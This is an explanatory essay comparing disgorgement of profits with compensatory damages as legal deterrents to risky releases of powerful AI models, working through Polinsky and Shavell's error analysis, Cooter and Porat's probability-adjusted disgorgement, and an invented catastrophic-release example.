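# Disgorgement of profits and compensatory damages as deterrents to risky AI deployment

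## The two remedies and the risk they are meant to deter

A court can order a wrongdoer to pay compensatory damages, which equal the victim's loss, or disgorgement, which equals the wrongdoer's net gain from the wrong, whatever the victim lost. Either remedy can also deter, since a person who expects to pay afterwards has a reason to take care beforehand. But the two sums can be very far apart, so the choice between them can decide whether a risky act is still worth doing.

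A company that develops a powerful AI model can gain a lot by releasing it early or without some expensive safeguard, but the release may carry a small chance of a disaster that mostly harms people who never dealt with the company. Legislators and judges who want to deter such releases by making companies pay must decide whether to base the amount on the harm caused or the profit made.

### A skipped precaution

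*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) compares the two remedies using an example in which someone fails to take a precaution that would have cost $1,000, and the failure causes $10,000 of harm. A landlord might, for instance, decide against replacing a corroded pipe, which later bursts and floods the shop downstairs. Compensatory damages would be $10,000, the shopkeeper's loss. Disgorgement would be $1,000, the repair bill the landlord avoided, because that saving was the landlord's only gain. *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2015) calls this the injurer's gain from "untaken precaution", meaning a safety measure that the injurer should have taken and did not. Much of what an AI developer gains from a careless release also comes from skipping precautions, such as running more tests or waiting several more months.

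American courts give the two remedies different purposes. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that compensatory damages redress the plaintiff's "concrete loss". For disgorgement, judges often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment, a summary of case law published by the American Law Institute (ALI). Judge Holly Thomas relied on it in the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n v. Sripetch* (2025), a federal appeal about penny-stock fraud. Under the Restatement, a conscious wrongdoer owes the net profit attributable to the wrong, which is the profit left after the court deducts legitimate expenses. The aim is to eliminate the wrongdoer's profit while avoiding a penalty as far as possible.

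The landlord's gain was a tenth of the shopkeeper's loss, but the gain can also be the larger sum. In an example Thomas borrowed from a legal treatise, a thief takes a $30 watch and sells it for $40. The owner loses $30 but can claim the $40. There may also be a gain with no financial loss, which was the issue in the penny-stock case. Ongkaruck Sripetch, the trader, objected to giving up about $2.25 million in net profits because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had not shown that investors lost money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his objection on June 4, 2026. ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution and Restitution 3d* (2026) summarizes the opinion as requiring a claimant to show only that the defendant interfered with a legally protected interest. There must still be a victim in that sense, and it is not obvious who that is when a developer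 puts everyone at risk at once.

Disgorgement is an established remedy in securities enforcement but unusual in accident cases. Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026), in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, report that the SEC obtained disgorgement orders for $10.8 billion, including interest, in fiscal year 2025, although a single long-running action accounted for a large share. Polinsky and Shavell note that courts deciding tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as careless injury) generally base awards on the victim's harm. In practice, then, the landlord would face the $10,000 bill, and Cooter and Porat present their scheme of disgorgement for accidents as a departure from current law. The injurer's gain matters more when a government enforces the law. Some US environmental penalties, for instance, must at least equal what the polluter gained by complying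 late.

Restitution is a narrower remedy than disgorgement where courts separate the two, though they do not always do so, and the Restatement treats disgorgement as one form of restitution. The distinction mattered in the Supreme Court of California's *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003). Korea Supply represented a Canadian company bidding to sell radar systems to the South Korean military and expected a commission of over $30 million. It alleged that the winning bidder, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, had won the contract through bribes and sexual favors, and it sought the profits under California's unfair competition statute. The court refused because restitution returns to a claimant what the defendant took from that claimant, the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply, and the statute did not let an individual plaintiff claim disgorgement beyond restitution.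 In the landlord's case, restitution would yield nothing, because no money or property passed from the shopkeeper to the landlord.

Two further kinds of payment can exceed both the loss and the gain. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant or deter a repeat of the conduct. American juries have sometimes set them very high, as in *State Farm*, where a jury awarded $145 million against an insurer for handling a claim in bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the sum was unconstitutionally large compared with the $1 million in compensatory damages. The Court set no fixed limit but warned that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would survive review. By that guideline, the landlord's punitive damages would normally stay below $100,000.

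A civil penalty, by contrast, is a sum that a public authority claims for breach of a statute, usually up to a statutory maximum. It need not be based on anyone's loss or gain. For example, under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a large developer that fails to report a safety incident or departs from its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

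### Expected harm and who bears it

The landlord's flood had already happened, but deterrence has to work earlier, when the harm is only possible. Economists compare possible harms by their expected value, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a person who faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. The expected liability is $10,000, the average amount the person would pay over many repetitions. A "risk-neutral" person, who cares only about averages, would treat this gamble and a certain bill of $10,000 as equivalent, while someone who dislikes risk would find the gamble worse.

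Precautions cost money too, so the economist's goal is not the fewest possible accidents. It is the lowest total of two costs, the cost of care and the expected harm that remains. Shavell illustrates this with an accident that would cause a loss of 100:

| Care taken | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
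| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best because it costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, whereas moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces expected harm by only 2. But an injurer who never has to pay for accidents considers only the cost of care, and so takes none. This is why most economic writing on accident law aims for people to bear the costs they impose on others. An injurer who bears both the cost of care and the expected harm has the same reason as everyone else to keep the total down.

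The aim also implies that some harmful acts should go ahead. Polinsky and Shavell call an act socially undesirable when the injurer gains less from it than the victim loses, so this test permits a harmful act when the injurer gains more. Many people find that conclusion uncomfortable when the harm is death, and Shavell acknowledges that the standard models usually omit ideas of fairness for convenience.

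How much of the total an injurer bears depends on the liability rule as well as the remedy. Under negligence, an injurer is liable only if it took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability it is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under strict liability, courts need only establish the harm and its cause, but under negligence they must also determine how much care was right and how much the injurer took.

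Negligence and strict liability also differ in who bears the risk that remains after proper care. If the law requires moderate care in Shavell's table, a careful injurer under negligence spends 3 each time it carries on the activity and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so the victims bear the remaining expected harm of 10. Under strict liability, the injurer would bear the full 13. Shavell concludes that negligence can produce the right amount of care and still leave too much of the activity. For an AI developer, the activity would be releasing models, and a negligence rule gives a careful developer no reason to release fewer of them, even if each release carries a danger that no known precaution removes.

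### Why a tail risk can go unpriced

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Its expected harm can be enormous, yet the people who create it may never feel that harm, partly because such losses are rare. If each release of some kind of model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten releases and about a 60% chance of none in fifty. A manager or insurer who judged the danger by past losses would most likely see none. Cooter and Ulen's textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* makes the more general point that liability guides behavior only as well as people can estimate the chance of an accident, and that those who underestimate it may cause too many accidents or too severe ones. People who overestimate it may take far too much precaution, and no one can tell from a clean record which mistake a developer is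 making.

A loss in the hundreds of billions may exceed everything the responsible company owns. The company would then be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full amount it could be liable for.

The market will not reliably fill the gap either. A customer who thinks a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or hold out for a lower price, so the seller bears some of the cost of the danger even without a lawsuit. Strangers cannot exert this pressure, and Shavell's basic model of accidents assumes that victims are strangers with no contract with the injurer, such as passersby near a blasting site. Someone who loses power or falls ill because a third party misused an AI model may never have used the model, and so had no price to bargain over. Some victims of an AI catastrophe would also be customers, but the price of their subscriptions would reflect the danger only if they knew of it,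 and even then only the danger to themselves.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer has finished a powerful model and can release it with or without a certain safeguard. All the figures here are invented. Omitting the safeguard would earn the developer $2 billion more, through lower costs and an earlier launch. It would also add a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs other people $1 trillion, and a 10% chance of a near miss, a smaller incident with the same cause, that costs them $100 million. The developer has $50 billion that a court could reach.

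The California act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical catastrophe is a thousand times that sum, and the near miss is a tenth of it.

The expected harm of leaving out the safeguard is:

- from the catastrophe, 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion;
- from the near miss, 10% of $100 million, or $10 million.

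Together they come to $10.01 billion, about five times the $2 billion gain. On average, the unsafe release therefore costs other people about $8 billion more than the developer gains, so by the economist's test the law should deter it. This conclusion applies only to leaving out the safeguard, since a developer that added it could still sell the model. The $2 billion is the extra profit over a safe release, just as the landlord's $1,000 was the saving on a pipe and not the whole rent.

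Almost all of the expected harm comes from the catastrophe, so the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody could measure well. The break-even probability is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would fall to $1.01 billion and the unsafe release would pass the test. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by that much about a new model. On the other hand, the calculation treats a single $1 trillion loss as no worse than a long run of small losses with the same average, while a risk-averse society would consider it worse.

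The developer's prospects look quite different from society's. It collects the extra $2 billion whether or not anything goes wrong, and in roughly 89 of every 100 such releases neither the catastrophe nor the near miss would occur. If the catastrophe did occur, a court could collect at most a twentieth of the loss.

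## The case for damages equal to the harm

Polinsky and Shavell prefer compensatory damages to disgorgement because courts make mistakes. They argue that a small mistake about the injurer's gain can have far worse consequences than a large mistake about the victim's harm. They circulated the argument in 1993 and published it in 1994.

### The remedies when the court makes no mistakes

In the model, each person can commit an act that benefits them and harms someone else. The gain and the harm vary from person to person, but both are certain to follow from the act, and each person knows how large they are in their own case. Everyone is risk-neutral, so a person acts whenever their gain exceeds their expected liability. Social welfare is the total gain minus the total harm from the acts committed. It is highest when everyone whose gain exceeds the harm acts and everyone else refrains.

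In this model, the court finds a person negligent if the gain it observes is smaller than the harm it observes.

If the court observes the gain and the harm correctly, the choice of remedy does not affect which acts are deterred. The landlord who saved $1,000 on a pipe and flooded a shop would lose $9,000 overall by paying compensatory damages of $10,000. Disgorgement would take the $1,000 and leave the landlord as well off as a careful landlord. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a person who would only break even does not act, which they treat as equivalent to a remedy that takes slightly more than the gain. On that assumption, both remedies deter every act whose gain is below its harm. Neither deters an act whose gain is above its harm, because the court would not find negligence and the injurer would owe nothing.

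### A $50 mistake

Suppose an act brings a gain of $1,000, and a court ordering disgorgement estimates the gain at $950. A person who expects this error will go ahead, because they will keep $50 after paying. They would keep the same $50 whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000, because the disgorgement award does not depend on the harm.

A mistake about the harm has much less effect. If the true harm is $200,000, a court could value it at $50,000 or even $2,000 and the person would still lose by acting. Only an estimate below the person's $1,000 gain would change the decision. A modest error can therefore change the decision only when the harm is close to the gain, and then society loses little because the two nearly cancel out.

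The same comparison applies to the invented AI release, in which leaving out a safeguard earned the developer $2 billion and created expected harm of $10.01 billion. Suppose for now that the developer were certain to pay. If the court underestimated the gain at $1.9 billion and ordered the developer to give up that amount, the developer would still keep $100 million. If the court instead charged for the expected harm and underestimated it by three quarters, the developer would owe about $2.5 billion, roughly $500 million more than it gained.

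To show what such mistakes could cost in total, Polinsky and Shavell imagine one million people whose gains range evenly from $1 to $100. The harms range evenly over the same values, independently of the gains. The best attainable welfare is $16.665 million. The court then makes errors in whole dollars, up to a maximum, in either direction:

| Largest error about gain | Largest error about harm | Welfare under disgorgement | Welfare under compensatory damages |
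|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 | $1 | $11.270 million (down 32%) | $16.658 million (down less than 1%) |
| $1 | $25 | $10.795 million (down 35%) | $15.948 million (down 4%) |

The missing 32%, or $5.4 million, is lost because the court underestimates some gains. With errors of at most $1, it puts about a third of the gains $1 too low. About 160,000 people whose harm exceeds their gain therefore go ahead for a profit of $1 each, and each does, on average, about $33 more harm than good. Compensatory damages still do much better in the last row, where the largest error about harm is 25 times the largest error about gain.

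Compensatory damages do not produce the better result in every case. Suppose an act is worth $100 to the injurer and does $98 of harm, but the court estimates the gain at $97 and the harm at $103, and so wrongly finds negligence. The injurer will refrain if the award is $103 but will go ahead, to society's benefit, if it is $97. Because of such cases, Polinsky and Shavell cannot rank the remedies for every combination of errors. They do prove that, however large the errors about gain, compensatory damages do better once the errors about harm are small enough. They also prove that disgorgement may still do worse however small the errors about gain become, unless those errors disappear. If the court understates the gain half the time, half of the harmful acts go ahead under disgorgement, and cutting the understatement from $50 to $5 does not change that fraction.

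### Whether the injurer can foresee the mistake

The analysis so far assumes that people know in advance how the court will err. Polinsky and Shavell also consider people who know only the odds of each error. In that case, damages equal to the harm are never worse than disgorgement, because whenever the two remedies lead to different choices, disgorgement allows an act that does more harm than good.

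But the potential loss is smaller in this version. When the harm is far above the gain, the court is certain to find negligence, and its errors about the gain average out. Disgorgement then costs the person the gain on average, so they expect to break even and refrain. Disgorgement fails only when the harm and the gain are close enough that the court might not find negligence. The result in which $50 is enough to justify $200,000 of harm therefore occurs only if the injurer can foresee that the court will set the gain too low.

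Some injurers can predict that a court will underestimate their gains. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, describes an advertising firm that breaks a contract with one client to take a better-paid job for another. The firm expects to give up the extra profit from that job but keep its relationship with the new client, which it has wanted for years. A company that knows which of its gains never appear in its accounts can likewise expect a court to miss them.

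Huang also offers a partial answer to the argument from error, which is to use both remedies. Suppose an injurer who gains *g* and causes harm *h* expects to pay compensatory damages with probability *p* and otherwise to give up the gain. Disgorgement leaves no profit, so the expected profit from acting is *p*(*g* − *h*). This is positive only if the gain exceeds the harm, as it would be if compensatory damages were certain. The chance of disgorgement reduces the possible profit and the possible loss in the same proportion, so it does not change the decision.

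Errors in estimating the gain also matter less when courts sometimes order disgorgement and sometimes compensation. In the $1,000 example, the injurer keeps $50 whenever the court orders disgorgement, but loses $199,000 if it orders compensation for a $200,000 harm. A chance of about 1 in 4,000 of having to pay compensation would cancel the benefit of keeping the $50. For a harm of $2,000, the chance would have to be about 1 in 21. The risk of error is therefore a much stronger argument against using disgorgement alone than against using it alongside compensation. But Huang's answer works only if the injurer could pay the compensation, and his analysis excludes injurers who could not.

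Sher (2017), in *The Best Welfare Point*, proposes combining the two measures by making the injurer pay for the harm plus half of any profit left over. If a manufacturer made $1,000 from extra production and injured a worker who lost $600, the award would be $800. Sher argues that this rule is less sensitive to courts' errors than ordinary damages. That is doubtful in the simplest case, where the court measures the profit correctly and misjudges only the harm. The award then falls halfway between the court's estimate of the harm and the profit, so it is below the profit exactly when the estimate is. The manufacturer would make the same choice under either rule but have less money under Sher's.

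### Useful acts under strict liability

Disgorgement has a second fault under strict liability, even if the court measures everything correctly. Strict liability makes everyone who causes harm pay, whether or not the act was worthwhile. Compensatory damages still deter only acts whose harm exceeds the gain, because a person who gains more than that can pay for the harm and keep the difference. Disgorgement takes the whole gain, so nobody has a reason to act, however valuable the act or slight the harm.

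Suppose a quarry earns $5 million from careful blasting that unavoidably cracks $100,000 worth of windows nearby. Under strict liability with compensatory damages, the quarry pays for the windows and keeps operating. If it had to give up the $5 million instead, it would close. This would save the windows but leave society $4.9 million worse off. In the example with a million people, disgorgement under strict liability would reduce total welfare from $16.665 million to zero, because no one would do anything.

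Errors in estimating the gain make the result more arbitrary. If the court underestimates the gain and the injurer knows it, the injurer will act however great the harm, and if the court overestimates the gain, the injurer will not act however valuable the act. Polinsky and Shavell are therefore not surprised that courts do not appear to use gain-based awards under strict liability.

How far this objection applies to AI depends on the liability rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as the current American default for governing the most advanced AI, and notes that the most prominent proposed laws have relied on negligence. Under negligence, a developer that took due care would owe nothing, and disgorgement would take only the extra profit from carelessness. Disgorgement would therefore discourage careful releases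 only if courts mistook them for careless ones.

The objection would matter more if legislators followed *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the nuclear power industry to propose strict liability for AI catastrophes, up to a fixed limit. A developer could then be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. If the remedy were disgorgement, the developer could lose all its profit from the release, including profit from uses that did far more good than harm.

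### What the court has to find out

Under strict liability with compensatory damages, the court must estimate the harm but does not have to judge whether the act was worthwhile. The injurer, who usually knows far more than the court about the gain and the available precautions, makes that judgment by weighing them against the damages it expects to pay.

This division of labor is especially useful when the precaution is research. Shavell explains that to find a company negligent for doing too little safety research, a court must decide whether the chance and value of success justified the cost at the time the company could have begun. Courts can easily get this wrong, and companies may respond by doing too much research or too little. A company may even avoid looking into a danger because its first results would be evidence that it could have done more. An AI developer deciding whether to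 test a model for a dangerous ability would face the same temptation. Strict liability weakens that temptation because the developer would owe the same amount whether or not anyone showed that it could have done more.

A court that orders disgorgement must still decide whether the injurer should have taken the precaution, because, as Levmore and Stuntz point out in *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law* (1990), it can take an enrichment only if it was unjust. It must then measure the cost of the untaken precaution, whereas a court awarding damages must measure the harm. Either can be difficult. Damages in medical malpractice cases are notoriously hard to assess, but it is also hard to say how much a doctor gained by letting a particular injury happen. Levmore and Stuntz observed that no legal system relied on restitution to control torts.

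Compensatory damages lose much of this advantage under negligence, the more likely rule for AI, because the court has to judge the injurer's conduct anyway. Under the negligence test of the American judge Learned Hand, an injurer is liable if a precaution it failed to take would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Huang notes that a court using this test can misjudge harm twice, when deciding liability and again when setting the award.

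But the estimate of harm does not have to be very precise. In Shavell's table of care levels, the accident causes a loss of 100 and moderate care is best. Under strict liability, an injurer who expected to pay any amount between 60 and 150 would choose moderate care. Under negligence, with moderate care as the legal standard, any amount above 20 would lead the injurer to take moderate care, because doing so avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only reduces expected liability. Errors in judging the injurer's care can narrow that margin.

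Shavell adds that exact figures for harm often do little to improve deterrence. A driver cannot know beforehand how badly a particular victim would be hurt or how much that victim earns, so courts could use rough averages without making drivers less careful.

But the averages must include the rare, very large losses. Shavell gives the example of an injurer who will cause an accident 10% of the time if it takes no care. Four out of five such accidents cause a loss of 100, and the fifth causes a loss of 500. The expected harm is 18, so a precaution that prevents the accident is worth taking if it costs less than 18. If a court limited damages to 100 because it considered a loss of 500 too unusual to count, the injurer's expected liability would fall to 10, and it would refuse any precaution that cost more than 10.

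Shavell also rejects reducing damages merely because an accident was improbable. Any accident looks improbable if described in enough detail, such as the minute at which a car hit a fence and the particular pickets it broke. This point is crucial for the invented release because nearly all of the expected harm comes from an outcome with a 1% chance.

When harm is uncertain, courts sometimes award almost nothing instead of making a rough estimate. Huang discusses *Freund v. Washington Square Press* (1974), in which a publisher broke its promise to publish an author's book. New York's highest court accepted that the author could in theory recover his lost royalties, but it considered the amount too speculative and awarded only nominal damages. Shavell suggests that a rough estimate of such losses may be better than leaving them out, since it would cost little to produce. If courts regularly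 leave out whatever is hard to measure, injurers pay too little on average, contrary to Polinsky and Shavell's assumption that courts' errors average out to zero.

### Legal costs and other concessions

Polinsky and Shavell accept that the gain is sometimes easier to calculate than the harm. A regulator may know what a pollution filter costs but not how many people became ill without it. They still think it could be a mistake to base liability on the cost of the filter. If the filter costs more than the regulator believes, the factory will save money by polluting, no matter how many people it harms.

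Polinsky and Shavell make a larger concession about the cost of litigation. In the American tort cases they cite, which exclude car accidents, the parties spent nearly a dollar on legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability. If larger awards lead to more spending, smaller ones have an advantage. They therefore suggest that, under negligence, the best remedy might be the gain "plus an additional amount" large enough to deter with high probability even if the court understates the gain. If the gain were $1,000 and the court's error never exceeded $100, an award of the estimated gain plus $200 would always exceed the true gain. It would deter the act as surely as an award of $200,000, with much less money at stake in the litigation.

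This is a substantial retreat, since it gives up compensating the victim and makes the award depend on the gain after all. It also requires the court to know how large its own errors might be, and an injurer whose gain the court has not imagined could still profit. But the proposal directly addresses the weakness that the argument from error exposes. In the invented release, an extra 25% would bring the award to $2.5 billion, or to about $2.4 billion if the court took the gain to be $1.9 billion. Either sum would make the careless release unprofitable if the developer were certain to pay. The proposal suits only negligence, because under strict liability the additional amount would discourage useful acts even more.

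Polinsky and Shavell mention two other considerations that can favor disgorgement, although they give neither much weight. The first is that, under negligence, victims who expect smaller awards have more reason to protect themselves. But the law already limits what victims can recover if they have not made reasonable efforts to avoid harm, and a stranger could often do little to avoid an AI catastrophe. The second is who can better bear risk, since compensatory damages protect victims from a loss, whereas disgorgement exposes injurers to less uncertainty. Insurance can make this difference matter less for ordinary accidents, but it may do less for a loss that strikes a whole country at once.

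### Assumptions that fail for an AI catastrophe

Harm is certain in the model, whereas an AI catastrophe is only possible. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if an injurer pays only when harm occurs, plain disgorgement deters too little even without errors. Multiplying the award could in principle correct for this.

The model also assumes that injurers can pay whatever they owe. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes that in practice a company's solvency usually limits its liability. Insolvency weakens compensatory damages most, because their advantage is that they increase with the harm. In Shavell's example, the threat of damages gives the owner of a nuclear reactor little reason to build an extra concrete shell that would reduce the harm only in an accident too large for the owner to pay for.

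The model also requires a court to measure the harm, which would be difficult. The court would have to put a value on deaths, lasting damage to institutions and small losses to millions of people, and some of the harm might not appear until years after the judgment. A very rough estimate might be enough to deter, but only if the court included these losses and someone could sue for them.

Finally, people in the model know how much harm they will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI with general abilities, argues that the leading developer cannot reliably assign probabilities to catastrophic outcomes, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The paper gives this as one reason liability could deter even catastrophes after which no court could collect. A developer that cannot tell survivable disasters from unsurvivable ones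 cannot safely ignore either, so the prospect of paying for the survivable ones makes it more careful about both. The paper still expects liability only to reduce the danger, not to deter completely.

Uncertainty could also have the opposite effect. Shavell points out that people sort the countless possible accidents into a few categories before deciding what to do, and may overlook an accident that fits none of them. The size of the damages makes no difference to a developer that has never considered the accident.

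## The case for taking away the gain

A developer will usually have estimated how much an early release would earn, even if it never imagined a particular accident. Disgorgement changes that calculation by taking away the gain. It comes from the old moral principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, which lawyers discuss as unjust enrichment.

The principle can apply even when nobody has lost money. Huang retells a case from the Second World War in which a packing company in Washington State secretly used a neighbor's egg-washing machine for three years. The neighbor had no use for the machine at the time and so lost nothing, but the state's supreme court let him claim the company's gain. Compensatory damages would have been close to zero, and a company that expected to pay nothing would have had no reason to ask permission.

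In economic terms, a company has no financial reason to break a rule if it knows a court will take away whatever it gains. But disgorgement would also remove the financial reason for useful acts. The quarry, for example, would close if a court took its whole profit over a few cracked windows. Disgorgement therefore suits acts that the law wants to stop altogether, and the economic case for it depends on which acts those are.

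### Charging for an act or forbidding it

Cooter (1999) distinguishes between acts that the law permits at a price and acts that it forbids in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*. A factory may have the right to bother its neighbors with noise as long as it compensates them. The court sets the price, and the factory decides whether the noise is worth it. But the law forbids fraud and reckless driving even if the offender offers to pay for the damage.

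A price should equal what Cooter calls "perfect compensation", a payment that leaves the victim exactly as well off as if the harm had not happened. To enforce a prohibition, he sets the penalty slightly above "perfect disgorgement", the amount that leaves the injurer exactly as well off as if it had done no wrong. This penalty does not depend on the victim's loss. A trader who makes $1 million from a fraud will give it up if the fraud is certain to cost slightly more than $1 million, whether the victims lost half a million or ten million.

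The choice of baseline also affects which awards count as punishment. If the landlord with the corroded pipe had to pay $5,000, that would be only half of the shopkeeper's loss, but Cooter could still call it punitive because it is five times the landlord's gain.

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, set out a theory of penalties in 1998 that also uses the gain as its baseline. In a passage that Huang quotes, Hylton writes that complete deterrence generally comes from "eliminating the prospect of gain on the part of the offender." Under his theory, the court first compares the costs and gains of the conduct, and it takes the gain only if the conduct fails that test. If the court judges correctly, useful acts escape liability and the penalty cannot discourage them.

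Hylton's approach conflicts with the constitutional limits on punitive damages, which compare the award with the victim's compensation. In *Due Process and Punitive Damages*, Hylton (2007) argues that the size of an award, even relative to compensation, does not show abuse unless one also considers its effect on deterrence. Suppose a company saves $10 million by breaking a safety rule, and the one victim who sues lost $100,000. With punitive damages of ten times the compensation, the company would pay $1.1 million in total and keep $8.9 million.

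Alaska law makes some allowance for this problem. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko quote the statute in *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*. It normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. If the defendant acted for financial gain and knew the consequences, the cap rises to four times the compensation, four times the gain or $7 million, whichever is greatest. The company in the example would face a cap of $40 million, although the constitutional limits would still apply.

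Cooter gives two reasons for the law to forbid some acts instead of putting a price on them. First, markets often set prices more cheaply than courts do, so the law makes people buy golf clubs from their owners rather than letting them take the clubs and pay damages later. Second, money cannot make up for some losses. No sum would make a parent indifferent to the death of a child, so a court has no perfect compensation to aim for. But people often agree on how careful others should be around children, and Cooter thinks jurors judge that duty more reliably than they value the loss. The law can then aim to make people meet the accepted standard.

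Another reason comes from Cooter, who argued in a 1984 article quoted by Huang that sanctions are better than prices when lawmakers can identify the right behavior but tend to misjudge the cost of departing from it. The argument for strict liability with compensatory damages is nearly the reverse. Both the right behavior and the harm are difficult to judge in an AI catastrophe, but a court might find it easier to decide whether a developer should have run a particular test than to value a loss of about a trillion dollars.

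Cooter limits punishment to deliberate or nearly deliberate wrongs. Even careful drivers sometimes miss a stop sign, and a good bottling plant occasionally ships a defective bottle. In his analysis, compensatory damages give people the right incentive to prevent such lapses, and anything more makes them too cautious. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose engineer accidentally switched off a filter should pay for the harm. The case for taking the gain is stronger if managers decided to release the model without the filter to save money.

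### AI releases that the law might forbid

In *Irredeemably Inefficient Acts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013), Alex Raskolnikov, another law professor, proposed a demanding test for acts that the law should forbid. The title refers to acts that clearly and inevitably reduce social welfare. De Geest's *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System* (2014) gives the example of stealing money, which never creates a surplus because the thief gains only what the owner loses. Raskolnikov calls other undesirable acts "contingently inefficient", meaning that they only sometimes do more harm than good.

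Few releases of general-purpose AI models would be irredeemable in this sense. The same model might help both a chemist and a poisoner, and a version with better safeguards might do far more good than harm. A clearer candidate would be a model that a company trained and sold solely for fraud, since no version of it would be worth having. De Geest adds that telling the actor what to do, for instance through rules on due care, can cure some contingently inefficient acts. An unsafe release of a useful model fits that description, because the developer could add the missing safeguard.

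The law could therefore permit the release but forbid leaving out a safeguard. If a court correctly finds that the safeguard was worth its cost, leaving it out did more expected harm than good, so a remedy that always deters the omission prevents nothing useful. Deterring such omissions is the most convincing use of disgorgement for AI, and it fits a negligence rule.

Cooter's argument about losses that money cannot repair could justify a wider prohibition. A society might decide that no company may expose strangers to more than a certain risk of mass death, however profitable or useful its model. But his method relies on an existing community standard, and people agree much less about how to test a new model than about whether children should wear seat belts. Developers' published safety frameworks could provide part of that standard, since a developer would struggle to argue that its own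 framework is unreasonable. California already penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

An economist applying Polinsky and Shavell's test would dispute the wider prohibition, because under that test even a very dangerous release should go ahead if the gain exceeds the expected harm. Others would reject the test because it lets a large enough profit justify a risk to people who never agreed to bear it.

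The amount to disgorge also depends on what the law prohibits. Huang explains that a court should compare what the injurer did with its best lawful alternative. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical release would have earned $6 billion with the safeguard and $8 billion without it. The gain from the wrong is $2 billion if the law permits the safe version, but the whole $8 billion if it permits no version of the model.

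### Dividing the saving by the probability of liability

Plain disgorgement works badly when the harm is uncertain. Suppose a company saves $1,000 each time it skips an inspection, and one skipped inspection in ten leads to an accident. If the company had to give up $1,000 after each accident, it would keep about $9,000 of every $10,000 it saved.

Cooter and Porat solve this by dividing the injurer's saving by the probability that it will be liable. Let *B* be the saving from the untaken precaution, *p* the probability of liability, and *D* the damages:

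*D* = *B* / *p*

If a company saves $1,000 by skipping an inspection and has a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, the damages are $10,000. The company then expects to pay one tenth of $10,000, which equals the $1,000 it saved.

No smaller award would deter carelessness. A careless injurer expects to pay *pD*, so it profits from carelessness whenever *pD* is less than *B*, or equivalently, whenever *D* is less than *B*/*p*. With a $9,000 award, the company would expect to pay $900 and would gain $100 on average by skipping the inspection. With an $11,000 award, it would lose $100 on average.

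Suppose the accident costs the victim $50,000. The inspection is worthwhile because it costs $1,000 and prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Compensatory damages would be five times the amount needed to make the company inspect. If *h* is the harm and every accident leads to liability, a precaution that prevents all such accidents is worth taking when *B* is less than *ph*, which means *B*/*p* is less than *h*. Cooter and Porat's award is therefore generally smaller than compensation.

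The result can change if injurers often escape liability. If only one accident in a hundred led to a successful claim, the company's chance of paying after each skipped inspection would be 1 in 1,000. The formula would then give $1 million, which is 20 times the victim's loss. Compensatory damages would be far too low, because the company would save $1,000 by skipping an inspection and expect to pay only $50 in damages.

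In the hypothetical AI release, the developer saves $2 billion by leaving out the safeguard. If it could be held liable only for the catastrophe, *p* would be 1% and the damages would be $200 billion. That is a fifth of the $1 trillion harm, but still four times what a court could collect from the developer.

### What the court needs to know

Cooter and Porat describe three forms of their measure that give injurers the same incentives but require different information. They call this result an "equivalence theorem" in an earlier draft, *Disgorgement for Accidents* (2014). A court can therefore choose the form that best fits the available evidence.

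Huang mentions two ways to allow for occasions when a risky act does no harm. The court can multiply the saving from one occasion, as in the formula above, which requires knowing the probability of liability. Or it can add up the savings from every occasion, including the harmless ones, which requires records of what the injurer did over the whole period but no estimate of the probability. A company that has an accident after one in ten skipped inspections skips ten inspections per accident on average, so its total savings average $10,000 per accident.

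Cooter's earlier paper calculates damages by dividing the cost of a precaution the community expects by how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. If people think a company should spend $100 to reduce the risk of a child's death by 1 in 10,000, liability for the death should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. That amount is meant to make the company willing to spend the $100, not to measure the worth of a child's life. Cooter hopes that using such figures consistently would even out the money companies spend on safety. He cites research by the economist Kip Viscusi that found American regulations costing from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved.

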